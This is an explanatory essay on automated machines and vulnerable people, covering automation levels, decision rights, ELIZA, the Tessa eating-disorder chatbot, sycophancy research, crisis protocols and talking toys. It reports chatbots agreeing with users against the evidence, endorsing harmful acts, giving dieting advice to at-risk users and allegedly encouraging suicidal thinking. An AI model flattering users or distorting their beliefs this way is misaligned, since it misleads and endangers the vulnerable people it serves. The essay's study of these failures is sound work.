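# Task-performing machines and vulnerable people: the risks, and how human decision authority is designed

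## Single-task machines, vulnerable people and decision rights

A task-performing machine is a device or program deployed for one function that acts without understanding the wider situation of the person it affects. Examples include insulin pumps, talking toys and programs that set benefit payments. When such a machine goes wrong, people can often protect themselves by noticing the problem, complaining or no longer using the machine. A vulnerable person is someone whose age, illness, disability, poverty or isolation makes it harder to resist, check or leave a machine, whether that person operates it or is only subject to its decisions. Research on the two together draws on engineering psychology (the study of how people work with automated equipment), ethics and the economics of organisations. Much of it examines who can start, approve, carry out and check a decision, and whether that person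 can really use the power.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human used to do the work. The machine doesn't need to be sophisticated, and a fixed rule is enough. For example, a program might stop a housing payment when the income on file passes a set limit. It compares two numbers and has no record that the extra income came from a single week of overtime. Other machines use a statistical score, such as a hospital program that estimates each patient's probability of returning within thirty days from the records of earlier patients. The score reflects how patients with similar records fared on average, and doesn't account for a neighbour who cooks for this patient. A single-purpose product can also contain a language model, which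 is a program trained on a very large amount of writing to produce text. A plush bear that uses one to tell bedtime stories can talk about nearly anything, but it may have no information about the funeral the child went to that afternoon.

When we say machines like these work "without deep intelligence", we are describing the product's task and the information it holds about its user, not the limits of AI in 2026. The model inside the bear may be one that engineers elsewhere use for difficult work, but the seller has given it one job and almost no information about the child.

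The child uses the bear, whereas a housing office uses the program to assess the tenant whose payment stops, and the tenant may never see the program or learn that it exists. Users can at least try to switch a machine off, though doing so can be dangerous for someone on an insulin pump. People who are assessed by a machine can't switch it off, and they can't check its output until they find out that there was one. Some people are in both positions, such as an older man who wears a fall alarm that also sends his care agency a weekly mobility score.

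### Vulnerability as a trait and as a situation

Rules that protect vulnerable people usually start with a list of groups, such as children, older adults and people with a psychiatric diagnosis. European law, for instance, forbids some AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. A list is easy to administer, but it treats vulnerability as a fixed trait that a person either has or lacks.

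The philosopher Florencia Luna argued against this in research ethics, calling for "layers, not labels". On her account, a person is vulnerable only with respect to something, in relation to someone and under certain conditions, and these layers can be added or removed. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots that address people in a caring voice. Its example is a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving a spouse. If the rules for older, chronically ill and isolated people conflict, a system can apply the strictest, so that every added trouble brings an added restriction, or it can apply whichever rule matches first, which is arbitrary. Lists of vulnerable groups also don't keep up with changes in people's lives, since someone who was not vulnerable in January may be vulnerable in March after a diagnosis, a divorce or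 a lost job. Labels can also stigmatise people, and they give others a reason to overrule those people's own accounts of what they need.

They replace the group with the vulnerability situation, a combination of four elements that together raise the chance of serious harm: the person's condition, the content of the exchange, the pattern developing in the relationship, and the setting of the product, such as permanent memory or round-the-clock availability. They sort these situations by what is at stake, which may be bodily safety, emotional regulation, sound belief, ownership of one's decisions, or attachment to the system. One conversation can involve several of these.

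Group membership still matters. Xu and colleagues concede that the most important risk to children may never show in a conversation, because a child can learn what a relationship is from thousands of ordinary exchanges before being able to question the lesson. The child's age is then the only available warning. Group membership therefore raises the starting level of protection, but Xu and colleagues hold that the situation determines the response.

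The argument is conceptual, and it is more convincing about people than about machines. It relies on cues of vulnerability, which a chatbot can get from what its users type but the housing program does not receive. If a tenant enters a vulnerable situation in March, the program will process the case exactly as it did in January unless a person with power over the case reviews it. For machines that judge people without talking to them, the situational view creates work for human staff, and a fixed list of groups may be the only protection that operates when the staff are absent.

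### Influence, dependence and error

These machines can harm people in three ways, which often overlap. One is influence, a change in what a person believes or does that comes from how the machine addresses them. It doesn't require a false statement. Xu and colleagues describe how a system can steer a decision by presenting one option warmly, or by gently repeating it until the choice feels like the user's own. They also point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models tuned for user satisfaction to agree with whatever the user has said. Each agreeable reply may be defensible on its own, but after a few weeks of them, a mistaken suspicion can feel like an established fact.

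A person depends on a machine if its failure or withdrawal would harm them, or if relying on it displaces other help. Plenty of dependence is fine, or at least worth it. A person with a well-functioning insulin pump depends on it heavily and may live better as a result. The displacement of other help is harder for the user to notice. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a companion system that becomes easier than people, then preferable to them, and then the only place where the user feels understood, while the user experiences all of this as things going well.

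An error is a wrong output or action, whether it comes from bad data, a bad rule, a software fault or use outside the intended setting. A program can run exactly as written and still be in error because its rule is bad. Errors of this kind are often harder for the affected person to contest, because the office checks the software, finds it working and closes the complaint.

Influence can lead to dependence when a machine's warm manner keeps someone coming back until other contacts lapse. Dependence in turn makes errors more damaging, and there is experimental evidence for this. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a study in which thirty people worked through simulation trials at various levels of automation, with several automation failures. Participants benefited most from having the machine carry out the actions while it worked, but they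 recovered less well from failures when they had been taken out of carrying out the task. Nobody's health was at stake in the simulation. It seems reasonable to expect a worse result for a frail person alone at home, who has less strength and fewer alternatives, but the experiment did not test that.

A machine's errors can also influence people's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and it affects professionals as well as patients and children. A wrong score then shapes what a caseworker believes about a family, and the caseworker's notes may become data for the next score.

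Measures meant to protect vulnerable people sometimes harm them. The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds call this pathogenic vulnerability. They distinguish it from inherent vulnerability, which comes with having a body, and situational vulnerability, which comes with circumstances like poverty or bereavement. A robot that a family buys to relieve a grandmother's loneliness produces pathogenic vulnerability if the family then visits her less.

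### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for describing how much of a task a machine has taken over comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The report examines how operators on the surface use cameras and mechanical arms to search for and handle objects on the seabed, and how much of that work a computer could take on. The scale has ten levels, which run roughly as follows in the form that later writers usually reprint.

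| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
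| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Selects and carries out everything, and takes no account of the human |

On this scale, levels 2 to 5 have a human in the loop, meaning that the machine's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. Level 6 has a human on the loop, meaning that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Level 7 does too if the action can still be undone. From level 8 upward, the person may not learn of an action in time to stop it. An override, a human decision that replaces the machine's output, is possible in principle at most of these levels but is of little use at level 9.

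Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. One problem with the scale is that it treats a task as a single unit. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a machine has a profile across the stages rather than a single level. A blood-pressure cuff that uploads its readings automates acquiring information and little else. The housing program has nearly the opposite profile, because the tenant types in the income figures and the program does the rest. A typing error then passes through three automated stages without anyone looking at it.

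Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a profile first by its effects on the human operator, including workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and only then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They reasoned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing it. The simulation study supports this. Participants performed significantly worse when they generated options jointly with the machine than when either the human or the machine generated them alone, so adding a person to a stage does not automatically improve it.

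Neither scheme specifies who the human is. This hardly matters in a cockpit or a control room, because the operator is a trained adult who can see the displays. But a medical device in a private home may involve a patient, a daughter, a pharmacist and a manufacturer, and whether "the human approves" is true depends on which of them is meant.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Terms from research on automated vehicles help distinguish these people. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) relate human control to ability, authority and responsibility, among other concepts, and argue that whether anyone can control a system depends heavily on its design and social surroundings.

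Ability is the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and perform it, including resources such as time. Authority is what an actor has permission to do, and it can be authority to exercise control or authority to change who has control. Control is actually influencing events through a working loop of perceiving, choosing and acting. Someone assigns responsibility to an actor beforehand, and others hold the actor to account afterwards.

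The framework ties these together with a rule that one can write as an inequality. For each actor and each part of a task,

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

No one should be held responsible for more than they were allowed to influence, or be allowed to do more than they are able to do. The most extreme violation is when a machine does the whole job while a human keeps all the responsibility.

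Designers sometimes deliberately break the rule that a person's authority should not exceed their ability. Engineers in HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, gave the car power to take over in an emergency too sudden for a driver to react. They still let the driver take back control, because the law required that drivers could always override the automation. For those few seconds, the driver had more authority than ability. A vulnerable person may face the same mismatch permanently, holding a right to appeal or override that illness or lack of money prevents them from using.

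A person who only supervises a machine also has limited ability to control it. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat inside to supervise. Flemisch and colleagues identify the operator's complacency and the controllability of the car as central to the accident investigation. The pedestrian had no part in the arrangement. Sometimes neither party is in control because each believes the other is, which the vehicle researchers call a control deficit. They consider this more dangerous than both parties steering at once, since a driver who feels the car pulling against them at least knows that something is happening.

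### Four steps of a decision and one pill

Writing in 1983 about organisations whose managers do not own them, the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided a decision into four steps, which are initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly). A decision right is the recognised power to take one of these steps. Decision authority is the decision right that settles the outcome when a human and a machine disagree.

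Fama and Jensen argued that when the people who run an organization do not bear most of the consequences of their decisions, those who initiate and implement decisions should not also ratify and monitor them. Otherwise managers approve their own proposals with other people's money. The same condition holds for most task-performing machines, whose makers and operators seldom bear the consequences of a wrong output. The comparison somewhat understates the problem, because shareholders who dislike the management can sell their shares, while benefit claimants have no similar way out.

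Companies that now give tasks to AI systems use coarser divisions. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, draws on thirty interviews with executives. It splits a decision into framing it, acting on it and learning from the outcome, then sorts decisions by risk and by ambiguity, meaning how unclear the data leave the answer. Where ambiguity is low and risk is high, it advises companies to set guardrails in advance, let the system act, have people handle exceptions, and make a named person responsible for improving the system. This is sensible advice for a telephone company, the briefing's main example. But the briefing measures high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, so a decision that harms a customer who never complains may not count as high risk.

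An invented case shows how the allocation of these rights can affect one person. Ruth is eighty-one, lives alone and has Parkinson's disease. A locked dispenser releases her tablets at fixed hours. A missed dose can leave her too stiff to cross the room, and a double dose can make her dizzy and confused. To prevent double doses, the dispenser withholds any dose she requests within three hours of the last one, and it counts a dose as taken when the lid opens. One morning at eight, the lid opens and the tablet rolls under the cooker. At twenty past eight, Ruth presses the button for another. The log records only that the lid opened, so the rule requires the dispenser to withhold the second tablet.

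| Step | The dispenser settles it | A nurse settles it | Ruth settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The software flags the request as too early | The software flags the request as too early | The software flags the request as too early |
| Ratification | Nobody that morning; a pharmacist approved the rule months ago | An on-call nurse reads the log and can telephone Ruth | Ruth reads a warning and chooses |
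| Implementation | The lock stays shut | The lock stays shut only if the nurse confirms | The lock opens if Ruth presses again |
| Monitoring | The manufacturer reviews logs each month | The clinic reviews the nurse's decisions each week | The pharmacist receives each override the same day |

When the dispenser makes the decision, the design operates at about level 7, because it acts and then displays a message. Only Ruth has the ability to see the mistake, since she watched the tablet fall, but she has no authority. If the terms of use also make her responsible for taking her medicine on time, the inequality fails completely. Monitoring comes too late to help her, and the monthly log will record the error as a correctly prevented double dose. The briefing's criteria would class this as a low-ambiguity decision because the data point clearly to one answer, but the data don't show that the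 tablet fell on the kitchen floor.

Giving the decision to a nurse puts a human in the loop at level 5, but withholding a dose takes effect during the wait for an answer. If the lock stays shut until the nurse answers, the nurse is reversing the machine's decision rather than approving it. For the nurse to have a real say before the decision takes effect, the dispenser has to release the dose when no answer comes within a few minutes, and that brings back the risk of a double dose. A car that gets no response from its driver can stop at the roadside. The dispenser has no equivalent safe default, since either releasing or withholding the dose can hurt the patient. The nurse may also lack the information to judge the case. A nurse who telephones learns about the cooker, while one with forty alerts on the screen sees the same open lid that the software recorded and will probably confirm the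 machine's decision.

Under the remaining arrangement, close to level 4, the dispenser recommends waiting and Ruth can override it. This gives much the best result on this morning. But suppose that on another day Ruth takes the tablet, forgets, and presses again. Her override then causes the harm the rule was meant to prevent, and the pharmacist reads about it that afternoon. Ruth is the same person with the same diagnosis on both days, so a rule for "patients over eighty" would be wrong on one of them, whether it allowed the override or blocked it.

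A designer could let the arrangement vary, so that Ruth decides by default and the nurse takes over after a second override within a day. That seems better than any of the fixed versions if the handover works and the nurse knows it has happened. If the nurse assumes that Ruth is still deciding while Ruth waits for the nurse, there is a control deficit, and the box stays locked. Someone must also have the authority to change the arrangement itself. If that is the manufacturer, a software update can remove Ruth's override overnight, and she may not find out until she next drops a tablet and tries to use it.

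## Chatbots for support and advice

A support chatbot can only produce text, which has no effect until the user believes it or acts on it. In theory, then, the user approves everything, which puts these programs at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. That approval protects users only if their judgment stays independent of the program, and most of the harm researchers have documented comes from the program's influence on that judgment.

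### ELIZA

The problem dates back to the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence on a remote typewriter, and ELIZA typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method in detail to show readers that it was only a collection of simple procedures. The program followed a script, a separate list of keywords and rules. The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions.

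One of his examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". ELIZA scans it from left to right, looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and finds "you". (If a sentence contains several keywords, the one with the highest rank wins.) It then tries the decomposition rules stored under that keyword until one fits. One of them is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. The rule fits, and it cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It comes with a reassembly rule,

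(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 stands for the third part. ELIZA throws away "It seems that", puts "hate" in the gap and types WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. It never looks up what "hate" means, and a made-up verb would have gone through in the same way.

When a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA either types a remark that would suit anything or reuses something from earlier in the conversation. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program was reusing a phrase it had stored earlier, but the reply reads like a therapist making a connection. The published conversation seems to be genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, run with a corrected copy of the script, reproduced the 1966 dialogue except in two places.

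Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that the person makes this assumption, crediting the conversation partner with knowledge and insight, to keep the sense of being understood. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because of how it talks is now called the ELIZA effect.

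Weizenbaum was disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. It also disturbed him that some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients in large numbers. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He concluded that people should not hand some work, including psychotherapy, to computers even if computers became good at it. His evidence was a handful of anecdotes, and he had no measure of how many users reacted this way or whether it harmed them. But the people in his anecdotes knew they were talking to a machine, so telling users that was evidently not enough to prevent these reactions.

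### Tessa

Almost sixty years later, Tessa, a much more carefully designed chatbot for preventing eating disorders, went wrong. It delivered *Body Positive*, a course of eight ten-minute conversations shortened from an older online programme of cognitive behavioural therapy. Its designers chose a rule-based program, in which people write the replies beforehand and the software only selects among them. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems the team met while refining Tessa for women at risk.

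A scripted chatbot can still answer badly. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites a user who told Tessa that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The article treats such replies as a sign that Tessa was never truly rule-based, and notes that the chatbot also included a proprietary AI algorithm. The reply is weak evidence that Tessa wasn't rule-based, because a fixed script that fails to recognise a sentence can easily produce a cheerful remark at the wrong moment, as ELIZA did. Although the reply was bad, a person had written it and could rewrite it.

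Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues tested Tessa in a randomised trial published in 2022. They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either to the program or to a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group at both three and six months, but the difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation each time. Overall eating-disorder symptoms improved more with Tessa at three months but not at six, and depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The odds of staying below the threshold for a disorder were roughly twice as high in the Tessa group at both follow-ups. This is a decent result for a cheap program that takes eighty minutes, but a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial did not compare Tessa with a person.

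The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered the chatbot Tessa to the public and also ran a telephone and online helpline with a few paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. In March 2023, days after the helpline workers had won recognition for a union, NEDA told them that it would close the helpline at the start of June. NEDA cited waiting times, the growing number of callers in crisis and its legal liability, and said that a chatbot was no substitute for the helpline. Staff and users still saw Tessa as the replacement, because it was one of the services that NEDA still offered once the helpline workers were gone. The women in the trial were at risk of an eating disorder, whereas many people who contacted the helpline already had one.

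In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its advice. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and weighing herself regularly. A doctor might give the same advice to someone trying to lose weight, but following it can keep a person with an eating disorder ill. NEDA withdrew Tessa within about a day.

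None of this advice was in the script the researchers had tested. Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature during a systems upgrade in 2022, and that its contract with NEDA allowed this. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. Both accounts can be true if the contract let Cass alter the program without asking NEDA, which would be the more worrying possibility.

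The four steps of a decision show what had gone missing by then.

| Step | Human helpline | Tessa as tested | Tessa in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation: proposing a reply | A volunteer | The program, from a fixed script | The program, in new words |
| Ratification: approving it | The volunteer, who could ask staff | The designers, who approved each line beforehand | Nobody |
| Implementation: sending it | The volunteer | The program | The program |
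| Monitoring: checking the results | Helpline staff | The research team | A user with screenshots |

After the upgrade, nobody could approve the new replies in advance, because the software composed them during the conversation. NEDA also had no effective say over the upgrade, whatever its contract provided. The helpline was closing, so users would soon lose the obvious place to ask about a strange answer. The only approval left was the user's own decision whether to follow the advice. Responsibility had therefore shifted to the person least able to carry it, because an eating disorder distorts the judgment needed for that decision.

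### Agreement with the user

Tessa gave advice that an expert could recognise as wrong for its users. General-purpose chatbots can influence people with answers that are much harder to fault, mainly by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often this happens and its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

Researchers gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts and counted how often the answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed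 47% of a set of plainly troubling actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the forum's quarrels and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants who were backed rated themselves as more clearly in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. They trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it.

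The smaller figures come from the real conflicts and are a better guide to real users. The design may also overstate the effect of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of the user with one that disapproved, and had no neutral group because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. The participants were American adults with a mean age of 38, each had a single conversation, and the researchers measured mostly what people said they would do. The experiments show that people with no special vulnerability can be swayed, but not how much further a lonely or frightened person would go.

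Two obvious remedies did not reduce the replies' influence in these experiments. Replies in a neutral, machine-like style changed people's judgments as much as friendly ones. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less and rate it lower, but it swayed them just as much. This controlled experiment with 801 people fits the earlier example of Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted to talk to ELIZA in private even though she knew it was a program.

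### Warmth and accuracy

A warm manner can change what a model says, so the finding about style does not show that warmth is harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot's replies in real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on these conversations, then asked the original and warm versions the same factual and medical questions.

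Warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also said they were feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief along with the question. In one illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

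Retraining can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers checked whether warmth itself was responsible. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Warm models also kept most of their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A company that relied on those tests would miss the problem, because they don't include users who say they are sad.

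The models date from 2024, and the researchers trained the warmth into them themselves, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about products on sale in late 2026. A developer who knows about the problem could presumably train against it. The mechanism still carries over, though. Of the emotions and relationships the team tested, sadness widened the gap most, and sad people are the ones companies build supportive chatbots for. Together with the *Science* experiments, this suggests that a kind tone harms users mainly by changing the content of the advice, and that a product could keep the tone if somebody tested the content on unhappy users.

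### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers measured the potential for each kind of distortion. An AI model read the conversations and graded this potential from none to severe.

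A severe case of reality distortion is one where the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information. For value judgments, it is one where the user systematically leaves moral questions to the chatbot, and for actions, one where the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The model also graded how vulnerable each user seemed, with an acute crisis counting as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

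| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability of the user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Severe cases are rare, but these chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

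The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort something, and the more often there were signs that it had. The same held for users who were attached to the chatbot, relied on it or treated it as an authority. These results call for caution because the same model graded both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed alarming could have scored high on both. The study also can't show which came first, because it looked at single conversations and didn't follow people over time.

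Most users asked for direction without being pushed, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" The chatbot answered, sometimes with a complete message to send to a partner or relative. Some sent it and regretted it at once. These people had formal authority over every decision but gave it up gradually, which no rule about human approval would have prevented. Users showed signs of having adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

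User ratings offer little protection. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but stayed favorable when users had acted on a false belief. A company that tunes its product to these ratings will get the wrong signal from the users who were misled the most.

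### Benefits in trials

Still, trials have found that chatbots can help, and for many people the alternative is a waiting list. In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile randomised 70 young adults to Woebot, a scripted program, or to an electronic book about depression. After two weeks the Woebot group had fewer symptoms of depression. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a rule-based program for people aged 16 and over who were waiting for eating-disorder treatment. The program is for the period before a patient sees a professional, a much more limited role than the one Tessa came to have.

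Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the best-known trial of a generative chatbot, Therabot, in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those who used Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% and symptoms of anxiety by 31%. Symptoms improved greatly, but some of that improvement would have happened anyway, and the trial again compared the chatbot only with a waiting list.

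In the Therabot trial, staff read the conversations after the messages had been sent. They intervened 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response from the chatbot. This is a human on the loop, with the authority and time to contact the patient. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a clinical team. A company that releases only the chatbot can't claim the same result, just as Tessa's trial provided no evidence about Tessa after its upgrade.

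### The lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged that its product had drawn him into an intense and abusive relationship. The company said it was heartbroken and took users' safety very seriously, and it later barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with her and other families. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had broken its terms of use and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.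 No court has ruled in these cases that a chatbot caused a death.

### Three kinds of law

American states have begun to pass laws that intervene at different points. Illinois restores human approval of AI decisions and assigns it to professionals with the training to refuse. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some kinds of support, but it may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

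Deciding what counts as therapy is difficult. The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and a general-purpose chatbot can discuss a user's depression for hours without claiming to offer therapy. A strict reading of the act could deprive people of tools like Therabot, while a loose one would not cover the conversations in the Anthropic study. The law also does little for people who can't find or afford a therapist, because only a therapist can exercise the right it grants.

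California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are built to meet a user's social needs over time. It lets the chatbot conduct the conversation, but the operator must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. People harmed by a violation can sue. The reminders probably won't change much, since knowing that the source was an AI did not make people any harder to sway in the experiments in *Science*. The referral is more useful because it gives the user a person to talk to.

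New York already required companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol. Its October 2026 measure bans design features that build emotional dependence in minors. Dependence can grow over months in which the user never mentions suicide and no single message looks dangerous, so nothing would trigger a crisis protocol. The ban also doesn't rely on children to notice the problem or appeal to anyone. But it doesn't help lonely adults. To apply it, someone has to decide when friendliness becomes a feature that builds dependence, and operators have to know which users are children.

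Tessa is a useful test of these approaches because nobody disputes that it failed. Illinois might well have treated it as self-help. A crisis protocol would have detected nothing, because Maxwell was asking about weight, not suicide. A ban limited to minors would not have applied to her, because she was an adult. A duty to get the charity's approval and repeat the safety tests before changing how the software composed its answers would have been much more likely to prevent the harm.

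### Whether chatbots can detect suicide risk

The main objection to crisis protocols is that nobody is good at detecting suicide risk. In *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2017), Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. It seems unreasonable to demand that a chatbot do what clinical researchers with full records can't.

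A protocol has an easier task than those studies did, however, because it has to recognise that a person is expressing suicidal thoughts now rather than predict who will die. Many people express such thoughts plainly, but indirect expressions are harder to recognise. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three leading chatbots, 100 times each. The chatbots handled the questions that clinicians rated as very low or very high risk fairly consistently and were erratic on those in between. Newer models may do better, but some people hide what they feel. In the Anthropic study, most conversations with a moderately or severely vulnerable user contained no explicit sign of self-harm.

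False alarms are a separate problem, and they come from arithmetic more than from bad software. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Take a million users, of whom 1,500 would be in that group, and suppose that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so the share of flags that are right would be

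1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

Whether 12% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If the chatbot gives a telephone number and continues the conversation, the ten thousand or so people who didn't need the number lose very little. If it ends the conversation, it may abandon someone who was talking about a bereavement and had nobody else awake to talk to. If it sends the police, a mistake can be frightening or dangerous, and users will learn to keep quiet. The objection is therefore a strong argument against drastic automatic measures but a weak one against offering help. For anything in between, a trained person should read the conversation before acting, as the Therabot staff did, but at this error rate they would have to read more than eight conversations for each real emergency.

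It will be hard to tell whether the protocols work. From July 2027, California's operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. A higher number could mean better detection, more people in distress or more false alarms, and the count won't include the people the chatbots missed.

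## Talking toys for young children

A talking toy gives a chatbot to a child who may be too young to read or to doubt what it says. Users of the chatbots in the previous section still made the final decision themselves, even when the chatbot was distorting their judgment. A three-year-old has little such judgment, so any real check on the toy has to come from its maker, the company that supplies the language model, or a parent.

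### From the microphone to the speaker

Talking toys are older than today's chatbots. Mattel released Hello Barbie in 2015. When a child pressed the doll's belt buckle, it sent a recording to a server, where software picked the best reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. A person had approved every sentence before any child heard it, as with the scripted version of Tessa.

The new toys have no such list. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways these toys start recording. The child may hold down a button or speak a wake word, and some toys listen whenever they are on. The toy sends the sound over the home's internet connection, and a speech-recognition program turns it into text. A language model on a remote server receives the text, usually along with the maker's standing instructions and some of the earlier conversation, and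 composes a reply. Another program turns the reply into speech, and the toy plays it.

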